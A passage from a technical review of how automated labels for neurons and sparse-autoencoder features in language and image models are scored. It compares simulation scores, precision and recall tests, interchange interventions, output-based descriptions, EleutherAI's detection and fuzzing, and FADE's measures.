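The source of the difference is clearest in the image classifier. Both methods were almost perfect when the candidate labels were 1,000 categories that don't overlap. Oikarinen and colleagues then added 400 broader categories, along with neurons that detect them, so a neuron for one breed of dog could also be matched with a label such as "dog".

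| | 1,000 separate categories | With 400 broader categories added |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform correlation | 0.9998 | 0.94 |
| Top-and-random correlation | 0.9993 | 0.44 |
| Recall alone | 0.9989 | 0.08 |

Top-and-random scoring is therefore good at rejecting labels unrelated to the neuron, but much worse at rejecting labels that are too general. GPT-4 probably writes many overly general labels, since a label based on a few similar excerpts usually fits them but may describe them too broadly.

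Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that output neurons could differ systematically from the hidden neurons that GPT-4 labeled, and they advise against relying too heavily on this comparison. They are more confident about the extra-labels and missing-labels tests, because the simulations show that the failures come from rare concepts and don't depend on the type of model. Passing both tests doesn't prove a method is good, but failing either is a reason not to rely on that method alone.

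They also suggest that researchers could keep oversampling strong activations if they corrected for it. The usual correction weights each excerpt by the number of excerpts it represents. If OpenAI's five top excerpts represented only themselves, and the five random ones represented the rest of the 60,000 excerpts, each random excerpt would have a weight of about 12,000. This would remove the bias, but the random excerpts would still rarely contain "2001", so the faulty label would usually still get a perfect score. Occasionally, one false alarm would reduce its score almost to zero. The correction needs far more than five random excerpts to be useful.

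### Selecting the highest scores

Keeping only labels that score at least 0.8 makes the problem worse, because it tends to select labels whose errors happened not to appear in the scoring excerpts. Suppose 1,000 labels are all too broad, and each has a 41% chance that its excerpts contain enough false alarms to bring its score below the cutoff. About 590 labels pass, and they are just as faulty as the 410 that don't.

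van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much automated scores depend on the texts drawn. They scored about 250 sparse-autoencoder features in each of two language models, and repeated the process with new random draws of activating texts. They then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that each feature always gets the same score, and 0 would mean that the scores contain no stable differences at all.

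For simulation scores, the values were −0.02 and −0.05, effectively zero. The ten highest-scoring features from one draw of texts overlapped with the ten highest from another about as much as two random selections would. When the texts stayed the same and only the wording of the labels changed, the values rose to 0.86 and 0.93. The score therefore depends on a label's meaning rather than its exact wording, but which features score highest depends mostly on the draw.

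This result probably exaggerates the problem for GPT-2 XL. The average simulation score in the smaller of the two models was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the corpus, so many of its features may have had similarly good labels, with few real differences to detect. Most GPT-2 XL neurons have labels that score far lower, and a score of 0.8 is too unusual to be due to luck alone. OpenAI also took half of its scoring excerpts from the top of each neuron's activation range, which makes scores vary less by chance than drawing activating texts at random. But among labels that scored above 0.8, chance could easily account for much of the difference in score, which would help explain why a higher score did not mean a higher F1.

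### Tests that use only generated text

Constructed text can solve the problem of rare false alarms, because the researcher can write as many sentences about 2001 as the test needs. But Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests based only on generated text have the opposite bias, toward labels that are too narrow.

Such a test counts every ordinary text as not fitting the label, although some will fit. Suppose a neuron detects colors and has the correct label, "color-related words". The test includes 20 generated sentences about colors and 1,000 ordinary ones, of which 100 mention a color. The neuron is active on all 120, but the researcher counts the 100 ordinary ones as activations the label failed to predict. The label's measured recall is therefore 20/120, or 0.17.

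To avoid this, researchers who use generated text tend to choose measures that these mistakes barely affect. A common one is the difference between the neuron's average activation on the generated sentences and on the ordinary ones. With 100 color sentences among 1,000, the ordinary average hardly rises, so the correct label scores well. But the label "shades of blue" scores just as well, because the neuron is active on every sentence about blue, and sentences about other colors barely raise the ordinary average. In the missing-labels test, this measure detected 99% of the records that were too broad but only 60% of those that were too narrow.

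The Stanford-led test mostly avoids this bias because it measures recall on existing passages. "Shades of blue" would have perfect precision in that test, but its recall and F1 would be low because the passages would include red and green.

The bias still applies to precision on its own. Precision doesn't measure whether a label covers everything the neuron detects, so a narrower label could easily have a precision above 0.64 without being a better description. The generated sentences may also be too easy, because a language model asked for colors is more likely to list "red" than "taupe". If neurons respond more reliably to typical members of a category, the labels' precision over the whole category is lower than 0.64.

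Oikarinen and colleagues also suggest having people, instead of a model, check the strongly activating texts to measure recall. This would cost less than having people judge a large random sample.

### Why recall is low

Rare text explains how a label with poor precision can score well, but not the recall of 0.50. If anything, recall should have been high, because a label scores higher on a sample full of strong activations when it covers them.

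The likely reason is that the score depends mostly on strong activations, whereas the Stanford-led test counts weak ones too.

In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in each of the five top excerpts. Its activation is 1 on 50 of the other 635 tokens in the scoring sample, for reasons unrelated to the label. The simulator predicts 10 on the five strong tokens and 0 everywhere else. The label scores 0.96, although it covers only 5 of the 55 tokens on which the neuron is active, so its recall is 0.09.

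The score also depends on which excerpts are used. In ordinary text, strong activations might occur on only one token in 10,000 and weak ones on about 8%. The same predictions would then have a correlation of only 0.34, because the many weak activations would account for most of the variation. The problem would therefore show up in a random sample, but it doesn't in the top-and-random sample, which has a much higher proportion of strong activations than ordinary text.

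When it wrote each label, GPT-4 also saw only the excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly. If the neuron responds more weakly to something else, there is little sign of it in those excerpts or in the score.

### Weak activations in an image model

Low recall matters less if weak activations have little effect on the model. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured that effect in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, using the image classifier ResNet-50. Its units are channels, each of which detects one pattern across the whole image, and they averaged each channel's activation over the image.

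The researchers set one channel at a time to zero and measured how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. They then sorted the images by how strongly they activate the channel and added up the sizes of the changes, whether for better or worse.

| Images, starting with the strongest activations | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
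| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

The 100 strongest images have nearly eight times the effect of average ones, but together they account for only 1.5% of the total. Several earlier labeling methods for image models used 100 images or fewer, so their labels described only a small part of what each channel does.

A neuron can also respond to different things at different activation levels. One channel in the last block of layers, neuron 136, responds to snow and skiing at the top of its range and to dog-like animals lower down. Labels based on the strongest activations mention only the snow. Another channel, neuron 140, responds to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds at different levels.

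Oikarinen and Weng describe each unit as a weighted list of concepts, such as 2.8 × "snowmobile" + 2.6 × "ski". The weights make it possible to predict how strong an activation will be, as well as whether it occurs. They tested these lists on 10,000 images, without oversampling the strong activations. For the last block of ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.38, twice the 0.19 of the best earlier method, with fewer than five concepts per list. But when they replaced the real activations with the predicted ones, they recovered only about 7% of the effect that is lost when a constant average is used instead. They think many neurons have no short description.

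This is only indirect evidence about GPT-2 XL, because a channel's average over a whole image differs in kind from a neuron's activation on one token. Most tokens may have nothing to do with a given neuron, whereas almost any image may contain some trace of a channel's pattern. Also, because changes are added up regardless of direction, many tiny, haphazard effects can make the weak activations look important even if those effects largely cancel out.

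Tigges and colleagues found that removing most of the weak activations in a much newer language model did little harm. This suggests the image results don't apply to every language model, although smaller dense models such as GPT-2 XL seem to depend more on weak activations.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) shows that weak activations in language models can sometimes be described well. It compares sparse-autoencoder features with features from transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block using only a few active parts at a time. For each feature, a language model wrote a label from 40 examples, four from each of ten levels of activation strength. The labels for transcoder features were more accurate, both overall and at the lower levels. The paper infers that transcoder features probably keep a single meaning across more of their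 activation range.

Giving GPT-4 examples from the whole range of activations might therefore improve the recall of its neuron labels, at least for neurons whose weak activations follow a pattern. The simulation score would be a poor test of this because it depends mainly on the strongest activations. Labels written from weaker activations scored lower in OpenAI's data, but the score could fall even if the new labels covered more of what the neurons respond to.

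## Whether labelled neurons affect what the model writes

If a neuron were active on every year in a text and on nothing else, the label "years" would have perfect precision and recall. But the neuron might not help the model predict which year comes next. It could make a comma more likely, or have almost no effect. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish between information that a neuron *encodes* and information that the model *uses*, and they ran a second set of experiments to test whether the model uses what the neurons encode.

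OpenAI's ablation score also measures effects on the output, but those effects may have nothing to do with the concept in the label.

### Swapping an activation between two sentences

An *interchange intervention* copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For a neuron with the label "years", it could work like this:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and store the neuron's activation on "2000".
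2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation on "2023" with the stored value. Leave everything else alone.
3. Read the model's next word.

If the answer is 2001, the neuron carries the year the model uses in this task. Any other answer counts as a failure, including 2024, which means the swap made no difference.

Write s for the first prompt (the source), b for the second (the base), and z for the stored activation of neuron a. The swap succeeds if

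output(b, with a set to z) = output(s).

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of prompt pairs for which this is true. To test a group of neurons, the researchers swap all their activations at once. They use only prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly without a swap, so a failure can't be due to the model being unable to answer the prompt.

A swap can succeed by chance. If the answer is "he" or "she", about half of all random pairs of names take the same pronoun, so the outputs will match even if the swap does nothing. The accuracy for a group of neurons therefore means little unless it is compared with that of a random group of the same size.

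### The tasks and the choice of neurons

Huang and colleagues chose six common concepts, which together cover about 80,000 labels, or 27% of the total. They wrote two tasks for each.

| Concept | Share of labels | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | convert miles to kilometers; say which of two years is later |
| Verbs | 9% | put a verb in the past tense; tell transitive verbs from intransitive ones |
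| Locations | 4% | name a country's capital; name a landmark's city |
| Names of people | 1% | choose "he" or "she"; name a person's office |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | put a verb in the past tense; name the next day |
| Plurals | 0.1% | make a verb agree; make a pronoun agree |

The researchers filled each task's fixed template with at least 30 different strings, then paired the resulting prompts at random to get 256 pairs. In the first 24 layers, they swapped activations at the tokens that express the concept. In the later layers, they swapped them at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

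They compared three ways of choosing which neurons to swap. One used GPT-4's labels, starting with the neurons whose labels for the concept had the highest simulation scores. Another picked neurons at random. The third used measured activations, choosing the neurons most active on the concept's tokens and least active on the other tokens in the test prompts. The groups ranged from 1% of the neurons, or 64 in a single layer, to all of them.

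### What the swaps showed

Choosing neurons by label worked about as well as choosing them at random on every task except numbers, where the labels did better than chance. Measured activations were by far the best guide on every task. Huang and colleagues conclude that someone who used the labels to decide which weights to edit would do about as well by picking neurons at random.

Neurons do affect what the model writes when many are swapped together. Swapping every neuron in the first layer had a strong effect, and the 20% whose activations best matched the concept accounted for about 80% of it. In the middle and later layers, swaps worked only when they covered several consecutive layers. But 20% of a layer is 1,280 neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as its label would predict.

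The comparison is less informative for concepts that few neurons are labelled with. If labels about plurals are spread evenly over the layers, each layer has only about six of them. Even the smallest group, with 64 neurons, must then consist mostly of neurons with other labels, so it could hardly do much better than a random group. Labels about numbers are far more common, at about 830 per layer, which may partly explain why they did better. They may also be more accurate, since numbers are easy to recognize from their written form.

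These results also concern different labels from the 300 high-scoring ones. Each layer has an average of only about 35 labels that scored 0.8 or more, counting all concepts together. High scores are more common in the early layers, but in later layers even the smallest groups must have included many neurons with mediocre labels.

### Is this a fair test of a label?

OpenAI never claimed that its labels would pass such a test. Bills and colleagues state that their method explains each neuron's activations as a function of the input text "without saying anything about its downstream effects", so a label can be correct even if its neuron has no effect on the task. But OpenAI also hoped to explain whole circuits eventually, which requires knowing what the neurons do to the output.

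Accurate labels can also fail the test when many neurons share a concept. If 500 neurons all respond to years and each contributes a little to the answer, swapping any one activation would barely change the answer, even if all 500 labels were perfect. The single-neuron result is therefore weak evidence against the labels.

This doesn't explain the results for groups, because groups of the same size had a large effect when the researchers chose them by measured activation. That method had the advantage of using activations on the test prompts themselves, while GPT-4 wrote each label from five unrelated excerpts. The labels couldn't reasonably be expected to do as well, but they should have done clearly better than chance if they identified neurons that respond to the concept, and on most tasks they didn't.

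Another difficulty is that a swap tests whether a neuron carries a *particular* year, while the label "years" covers years in general. If a neuron's activation is 3 on every year, the label is perfect, but the swap only replaces a 3 with another 3. The neurons chosen by measured activation often passed anyway, so their activations must differ enough between words. A swap between "2023" and an unrelated word such as "college" would be a better test of a general label. Huang and colleagues' definition allows such swaps, but they filled their test prompts with strings that fit the concept.

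The paper acknowledges that failing one task doesn't refute a label. Of two neurons labeled "numerical values", one might detect numbers and the other compare them. A single success would be strong evidence for a label, whereas each failure only makes it somewhat less credible.

### One neuron that can change an answer

Individual neurons can clearly affect what newer models write. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They calculated how much each neuron contributed to the answer and read the labels of the most important ones. One was labelled "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". For most of the questions, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", by multiplying this neuron's activation by a factor between 0 and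 2.

This result shows that a single neuron can matter, but the test differs from Huang and colleagues'. It shows that the neuron helps determine whether the model names a capital, but not that the neuron encodes which capital to name. The researchers also found the neuron by its effect and only then used its label to interpret it. Searching the labels for "capital" might have turned up many neurons with no such effect.

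For the Dallas question, the calculation found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, scaling the activations changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. The labels were therefore useful for forming hypotheses about these neurons, though the researchers had chosen neurons whose labels made sense.

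### Separate scores for inputs and outputs

A neuron's effect on the output may need a separate description from the text that activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on text about bidding and competition and makes the word "war" more likely, as in "bidding war" or "culture war". A complete description of this feature includes both what activates it and what it makes more likely.

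They test each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model writes five sentences that fit the description and five unrelated ones. The description passes if the feature's average peak activation is higher in the sentences that fit. For the output test, they fix the feature at unusually strong values while the subject model continues a few open-ended prompts, such as "I think". They do the same with two random features. A judge model then chooses which of the three sets of texts matches the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

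The researchers compared the usual descriptions, written from strongly activating texts, with two kinds based on outputs:

- *Vocabulary projection* multiplies the feature's output vector by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. An explainer model then describes the tokens that the feature most strongly promotes or suppresses.
- *Token change* sets the feature to a high value on 32 short random texts and records which tokens' scores change the most. The explainer describes those tokens.

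The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test for 2,560 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Description based on | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Activating texts, best of several by simulation score | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| Token change | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three kinds of data, one new description | 86.2 | 41.8 |
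| All three descriptions joined together | 84.9 | 44.6 |

The usual descriptions, which resemble OpenAI's labels, pass the output test 36.9% of the time, barely above chance. If the judge is always right when a description fits and guesses otherwise, only about 5% of these descriptions fit, compared with about 19% for vocabulary projection. Choosing the best description by simulation score helps more with inputs than with outputs. The descriptions chosen this way come from the research group Transluce, which also supplied the labels in the Dallas experiment.

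The input test is easy to pass. If a neuron's activations vary at random, a meaningless description would pass about half the time, so the 85.6% pass rate can't be compared with the precision in the Stanford-led test. Sparse-autoencoder features have lower pass rates partly because their activations are often exactly zero on all ten sentences, which is a tie and counts as a failure.

Descriptions based on activating texts sometimes predicted outputs better than output-based descriptions did. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that for features from the running state of the base Llama 3.1 8B model, descriptions from activating texts passed the output test 71.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those from vocabulary projection, an output-based method. Combining the methods often worked best. For similar features in Gemma-2 2B, the combined descriptions passed 66.9% of the time, while no single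 method exceeded 56.5%.

The output test may favor descriptions that list words, because the judge is told to look for the description's literal words as well as its themes. The researchers also call the test "fairly noisy". But six graduate students who rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features also found that activating texts were the better guide to inputs and vocabulary projection was the better guide to outputs.

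The two kinds of description often differ. Among 100 Gemma features whose descriptions passed both tests, the two descriptions were similar for 41. For 23, they covered complementary aspects of the feature, as in the "war" example, and for another 23, the output description was more general. The remaining 13 had descriptions with no clear relation to each other.

### When inputs and effects come apart

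In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found a similar division between features in two Gemma-2 models. Features in the first half of the layers mostly detected particular tokens, while those in the last third mostly promoted particular tokens in the output. Few features did both. One early feature was active on "primary", but amplifying it didn't make the model write about anything primary. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A later feature made the model write about hair, although the tokens that activated it most were not words for hair.

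Choosing features by their effect made them more useful for steering, which means changing a model's output by adjusting its activations. The researchers report scores two to three times as high as earlier ones on a standard benchmark, but much of that gain came from other differences in method. In their own runs, removing features with weak effects raised the score by a factor of 1.9 in one layer (from 0.293 to 0.546) and 1.2 in another (from 0.387 to 0.470).

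A stricter output test would measure how much of the described concept appears in the text, without a choice among three sets. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, do this by multiplying a neuron's activation by several factors and having a language model judge the continuations. If R₀ is the share that express the concept when the neuron is set to zero, and R is the highest share at any factor, then

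faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀),

or zero if R is below R₀. If the concept appears in 10% of texts at zero and 40% at the best factor, the score is 0.33. Because R is the highest of several results, chance alone can push the score somewhat above zero.

Descriptions of a neuron's outputs also have to account for effects later in the text. Vocabulary projection shows only what a neuron adds directly to the next-token scores, and it works less well in early layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *ADAG* that, more than half the time, the first-layer neuron contributing most to a prediction was at an earlier token. Their method traces each neuron's activation back to the input tokens that caused it and forward to the possible next words it affects. A language model then writes one description for each direction.

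The test covered eight groups of neurons from the state-capital task. Each description's score was the correlation between its predictions and the measured values. Automated descriptions averaged 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while descriptions written by people averaged 0.78 and 0.65. But the automated method has an advantage because it writes several candidates and keeps the one that scores best on the same examples used in the test. It is therefore unclear how well its descriptions would do on new questions.

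## Later measurements of precision and recall

Later studies have mostly tested sparse-autoencoder features rather than neurons, and most of their measures detect one kind of error much better than the other. None repeats the Stanford-led test on the same labels. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* comes closest, with a test of 60 random GPT-2 XL neurons. That test can detect only false alarms, because it uses texts written to fit the label and does not include a search for other inputs that activate the neuron.

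Using a newer explainer does not seem to solve the problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five descriptions of each neuron, which averaged 0.65 on the same test, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4's labels and 0.5 for chance. The best of the five scored 0.85, but part of that gain was luck, since the best of five descriptions written for other neurons scored 0.65.

Labels for other models scored no higher. Those from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' work scored 0.55 for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 0.57 for features in GPT-2 Small and 0.58 for features in Gemma-2. As with GPT-2 XL, averaging activations over long texts may have lowered these scores.

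### EleutherAI's four scores

In July 2024, EleutherAI published four ways to score a feature's label, designed partly to reduce costs. It estimated that labeling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

- *Detection* gives a language model the label and some passages, and asks which passages activate the feature. EleutherAI used 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random passages on which the feature was inactive.
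- *Fuzzing* marks some tokens in each passage and asks whether they are the right ones. In 50 passages the marked tokens activated the feature, and in 20 they did not.
- *Generation* has a language model write ten passages from the label and counts how many activate the feature.
- *Comparison with similar features* replaces the random passages with ones that activate a feature pointing in nearly the same direction. A label has to be exact to tell the two apart.

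Detection can in principle find both labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow. EleutherAI scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of activating and inactive passages that the model classifies correctly. For the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it fits all 50 activating passages. If one of the 20 random inactive passages contains "stop", the label scores (1.00 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.975. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. If half of the activating passages have "won't" instead, it scores (0.50 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.75.

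Detection therefore penalizes a narrow label much more than a broad one. Generation has the opposite bias, and the narrow label gets a perfect score because every sentence with "don't stop" activates the feature. Boggust and colleagues also say that overly broad labels do badly on generation, while overly narrow ones do badly on detection and fuzzing.

EleutherAI tried generation on 300 labels for GPT-2 features and found that for "a significant fraction" of them, the sentences a model wrote from the label did not activate the feature. It suggested that the model may have been too weak or that the labels may have left out necessary context. In fuzzing, the scoring model mostly failed to notice when the wrong tokens were marked, even though they were chosen at random.

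Passages that activate a similar feature should reveal false alarms better than random text, but EleutherAI put its results on them in an appendix because it had not fully accounted for features that are active together. A passage that activates both features isn't a counterexample to either label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by using only passages where the similar feature is active and the labeled one is not. It tests each label on up to 50 of these passages and on 50 random inactive ones.

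### How far the scores agree

EleutherAI compared its scores with OpenAI's simulation score. The average of detection and fuzzing had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation, or about 37% shared variance. This shows that detection and fuzzing, which take less compute, measure something similar to simulation, but not that they are accurate. Simulation often fails to detect when a label is too broad, and EleutherAI did not treat it as ground truth.

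In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) scored 800 labels for features in Gemma-2 9B, using 100 activating and 100 inactive passages for each. Fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.74 with simulation scores, compared with only 0.46 for detection scores. Fuzzing and simulation both depend on identifying the right tokens, while detection requires only identifying the right passage.

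Individual labels show the difference. One feature's label, which begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the marked words, such as "is", were plainly verbs of that kind. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because almost any passage contains such a verb and the label doesn't specify which ones activate the feature. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Recognizing a marked web address is easy, but a simulator also has to predict which parts of the address activate the feature.

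A wrong label can also score well on both detection and fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues labeled one feature twice. The label written from its strongest activations described buffers as things that separate or protect, and it scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. The label written from the whole range of activations covered "spatial or temporal separation (buffers, zones, or cushions)" as well as "buff" and "Buffy", and it scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection.

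But the activating passages also contain "buffet", "rebuffs" and the goalkeeper Buffon, so the feature may respond only to the letters "buff". If so, the explanation produces a false positive whenever it predicts activation on "cushion". The high scores do not rule this out, because random passages seldom mention cushions. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

A stronger explainer also did not help much in their tests. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only a little higher than those by Llama 3.1 70B, and both did about as well as labels written by a person.

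### Generated text and ordinary text in one test

Puri and colleagues combined the two approaches in FADE. FADE has a faithfulness score for a unit's effect on the output and three measures of how well a label describes the inputs.

*Clarity* compares activations on texts that a language model writes from the label with activations on random texts. If AUC is the chance that a written text has the higher activation, then

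clarity = |2 × AUC − 1|

which is 0 when the two sets can't be told apart and 1 when they separate completely. It mainly detects false alarms. Because of the absolute value, a label also gets credit if its texts activate the unit *less* than random ones do. This is intended for neurons that represent a concept by negative values.

The other two measures use ordinary texts drawn from different parts of the unit's activation range. GPT-4o mini judges whether each text expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all, and Puri and colleagues discard the partial cases. *Responsiveness* applies the clarity formula to the texts that do and don't express the concept. *Purity* asks whether the strongest activations all fit the label. It goes down the texts from the highest activation to the lowest and computes

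purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of texts down to point j that express the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all concept texts found by then. Puri and colleagues call p precision, but in the terms used here it is the label's recall among activations at least that strong, so low purity means missed activations.

They tested 1,000 random units in one layer of each model. The table gives the averages for Gemma-2 2B. Neuronpedia is a public directory of features and their automated labels.

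| Units | Labels from | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 16,000-feature autoencoder | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 65,000-feature autoencoder | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 16,000-feature autoencoder | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 65,000-feature autoencoder | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

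Both errors therefore occur in newer models, but the balance between them differs for features and neurons. Features had higher purity than neurons, as expected if each feature has fewer unrelated meanings, but their labels had lower clarity. Puri and colleagues found that some features had labels close to the right concept but not exact enough for generating text that activated the feature. This problem was worse in larger autoencoders, probably because they divide concepts more finely.

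A clarity of 0.43 means that a written text activates the unit more than a random one about 72% of the time, assuming the difference is in the expected direction. Neither 0.43 nor 0.72 is a precision, because a text can activate the unit more than a random one does without activating it much. Purity isn't a recall either, because its value for a meaningless label depends on how many of the texts express the concept.

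Using a better explainer or more examples helped only a little. On features, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o as the explainer raised clarity from 0.58 to 0.61 and purity from 0.70 to 0.73. On neurons, giving the explainer 50 examples instead of five (the number OpenAI used) raised clarity from 0.63 to 0.69 and purity from 0.59 to 0.62.

Some of the measured error comes from the judge. When GPT-4o rated a text as clearly expressing a concept, GPT-4o mini agreed 79% of the time. If GPT-4o mini rejects a text that fits, a correct label appears to have missed an activation, although some of the disagreements may only have moved texts into the discarded middle group.

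FADE also provides evidence on whether labels with high simulation scores have fewer of these errors. Puri and colleagues took published labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and compared the top 10% by simulation score with all the labels they had sampled. The top labels had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness, but worse purity. This agrees with the Stanford-led finding that, among labels scoring at least 0.8, a higher score did not mean a higher F1, and extends it to a wider range of scores. However, the model that wrote these labels had been trained on descriptions chosen for their simulation scores, so the comparison may not apply to GPT-4's labels.

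### One label, two verdicts

Puri and colleagues examined a feature that is active on the phrase "under someone's belt", as in "three wins under his belt", but its label is just "belt". The following invented counts show how clarity and purity can differ for such a label.

A language model writes ten texts about belts. Most concern leather belts, seat belts and conveyor belts, and only one uses the idiom. The feature activates on that text and has zero activation on the other nine and on every random text. The written text has the higher activation in 10% of comparisons with random texts and ties in the other 90%. Each tie counts as half, so AUC is 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55, and clarity is 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10.

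The researcher then takes 100 ordinary texts. The feature is active on ten, all of which contain the idiom, and one of the other 90 mentions a leather belt. The judge accepts all 11 as texts with a belt in them. Ranked by activation, the top ten texts all fit the label, so p is 1 until r reaches 10/11. The leather belt text has zero activation, like the 89 texts without a belt, so it is counted only when all 100 texts are included and p is 11/100. Purity is 10/11 × 1 + 1/11 × 0.11 = 0.92.

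The label has a precision of 0.10 on the written texts and a recall of 1 on the ordinary ones. It would probably also score high on detection, because 20 random passages are unlikely to mention a belt.

### Why a generated text can fail

When a text written from a label doesn't activate the unit, the label may be wrong, the text may be a poor example of it, or the unit may respond to only part of the concept it represents. Two further checks can usually distinguish these causes. Someone can read the text to see whether it fits the label, and a language model can write new texts from the unit's activating examples without seeing the label.

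| Does the text fit the label? | Do texts written from the examples activate the unit? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | not needed | poor text generator |
| Yes | yes | wrong label |
| Yes | no | feature unreliable on its own concept |

Wrong labels are part of the problem. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions, although it tracks the programming language Dart. Texts written from the Neuronpedia label did not activate it. In Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test, a model writes texts from examples alone. They had first tried adding automated labels to the prompt, but this made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

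Their main results show how often the feature itself is at fault. They sampled 10,000 features from an autoencoder for Gemma-2 2B with about a million features, and kept the 2,061 that were active often enough and stayed active on short excerpts. Of these, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Yet 82 of those 1,347 (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The correlation between interpretability score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

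Such failures can happen when a more specific feature is active instead. A feature for mathematics may be inactive on a passage about algebra because a separate algebra feature is active there. The label "mathematics" then wrongly predicts that the feature is active, even though it describes the rest of the feature's behavior well. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features, but between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. This suggests that such failures become more common as concepts are divided more finely.

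Poor writing does not explain many of the failures. Human annotators compared 62 of the failed texts with real activating examples, without knowing which texts had failed. They rated 79% as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that activated the feature. Only one failed text seemed unrelated to the examples.

However, this check can understate the reliability of a feature that needs some context neither the writer nor the annotator notices. A text without that context will look suitable but won't activate the feature. Such a feature is reliable but narrower than it looks, and a better label could describe it correctly. The researchers' filter also favors simple features because it excludes any that need a long context. It removed 79% of the features sampled from the million-feature autoencoders, so sensitivity over all features may well be lower.

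Only learned features can be unreliable in this way, because when a neuron is inactive on a text that fits its label, the label is wrong.

### The same meaning in other words and scripts

Another way to look for false alarms is to translate the text, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian to test features in Gemma-3 27B that had Neuronpedia labels written by Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Serbian has both a Latin and a Cyrillic alphabet, and converting between them changes only the letters.

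Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described the sentence's content. The table gives the percentage of cases in which such a feature was inactive on another version of the sentence. Karne calls this the miss rate, but in the terms used here each case is a false alarm.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
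|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

A feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on every version of a sentence about a Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic, an exception that a reader could not predict from the label.

The gap between English and Serbian is partly due to how the features were selected, since every feature had to be active on the English original. This can't explain the difference between the two Serbian alphabets, which played no part in the selection. Poor text is also an unlikely explanation, because professional translators produced the original versions and native speakers checked the paraphrases.

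The test is strict because it checks only the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active only earlier in the sentence counts as inactive. The rates also reflect the features as much as the labels. They barely changed when Karne included features whose labels described something other than content, and labels from Claude and Gemini gave nearly the same results.

### Tests that can find both errors

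*Beyond Top Activations* had people judge inputs from the whole activation range, which can reveal missed activations as well as false alarms. It studied vision models, so its results concern images, not text. It tested labels from five methods on 100 random neurons from each of two models, for a total of 1,000 neuron-label pairs. For each pair, two people judged whether each of 90 images contained the concept, and the researchers compared the answers with the neuron's activations. The study cost $720, or 72 cents a pair.

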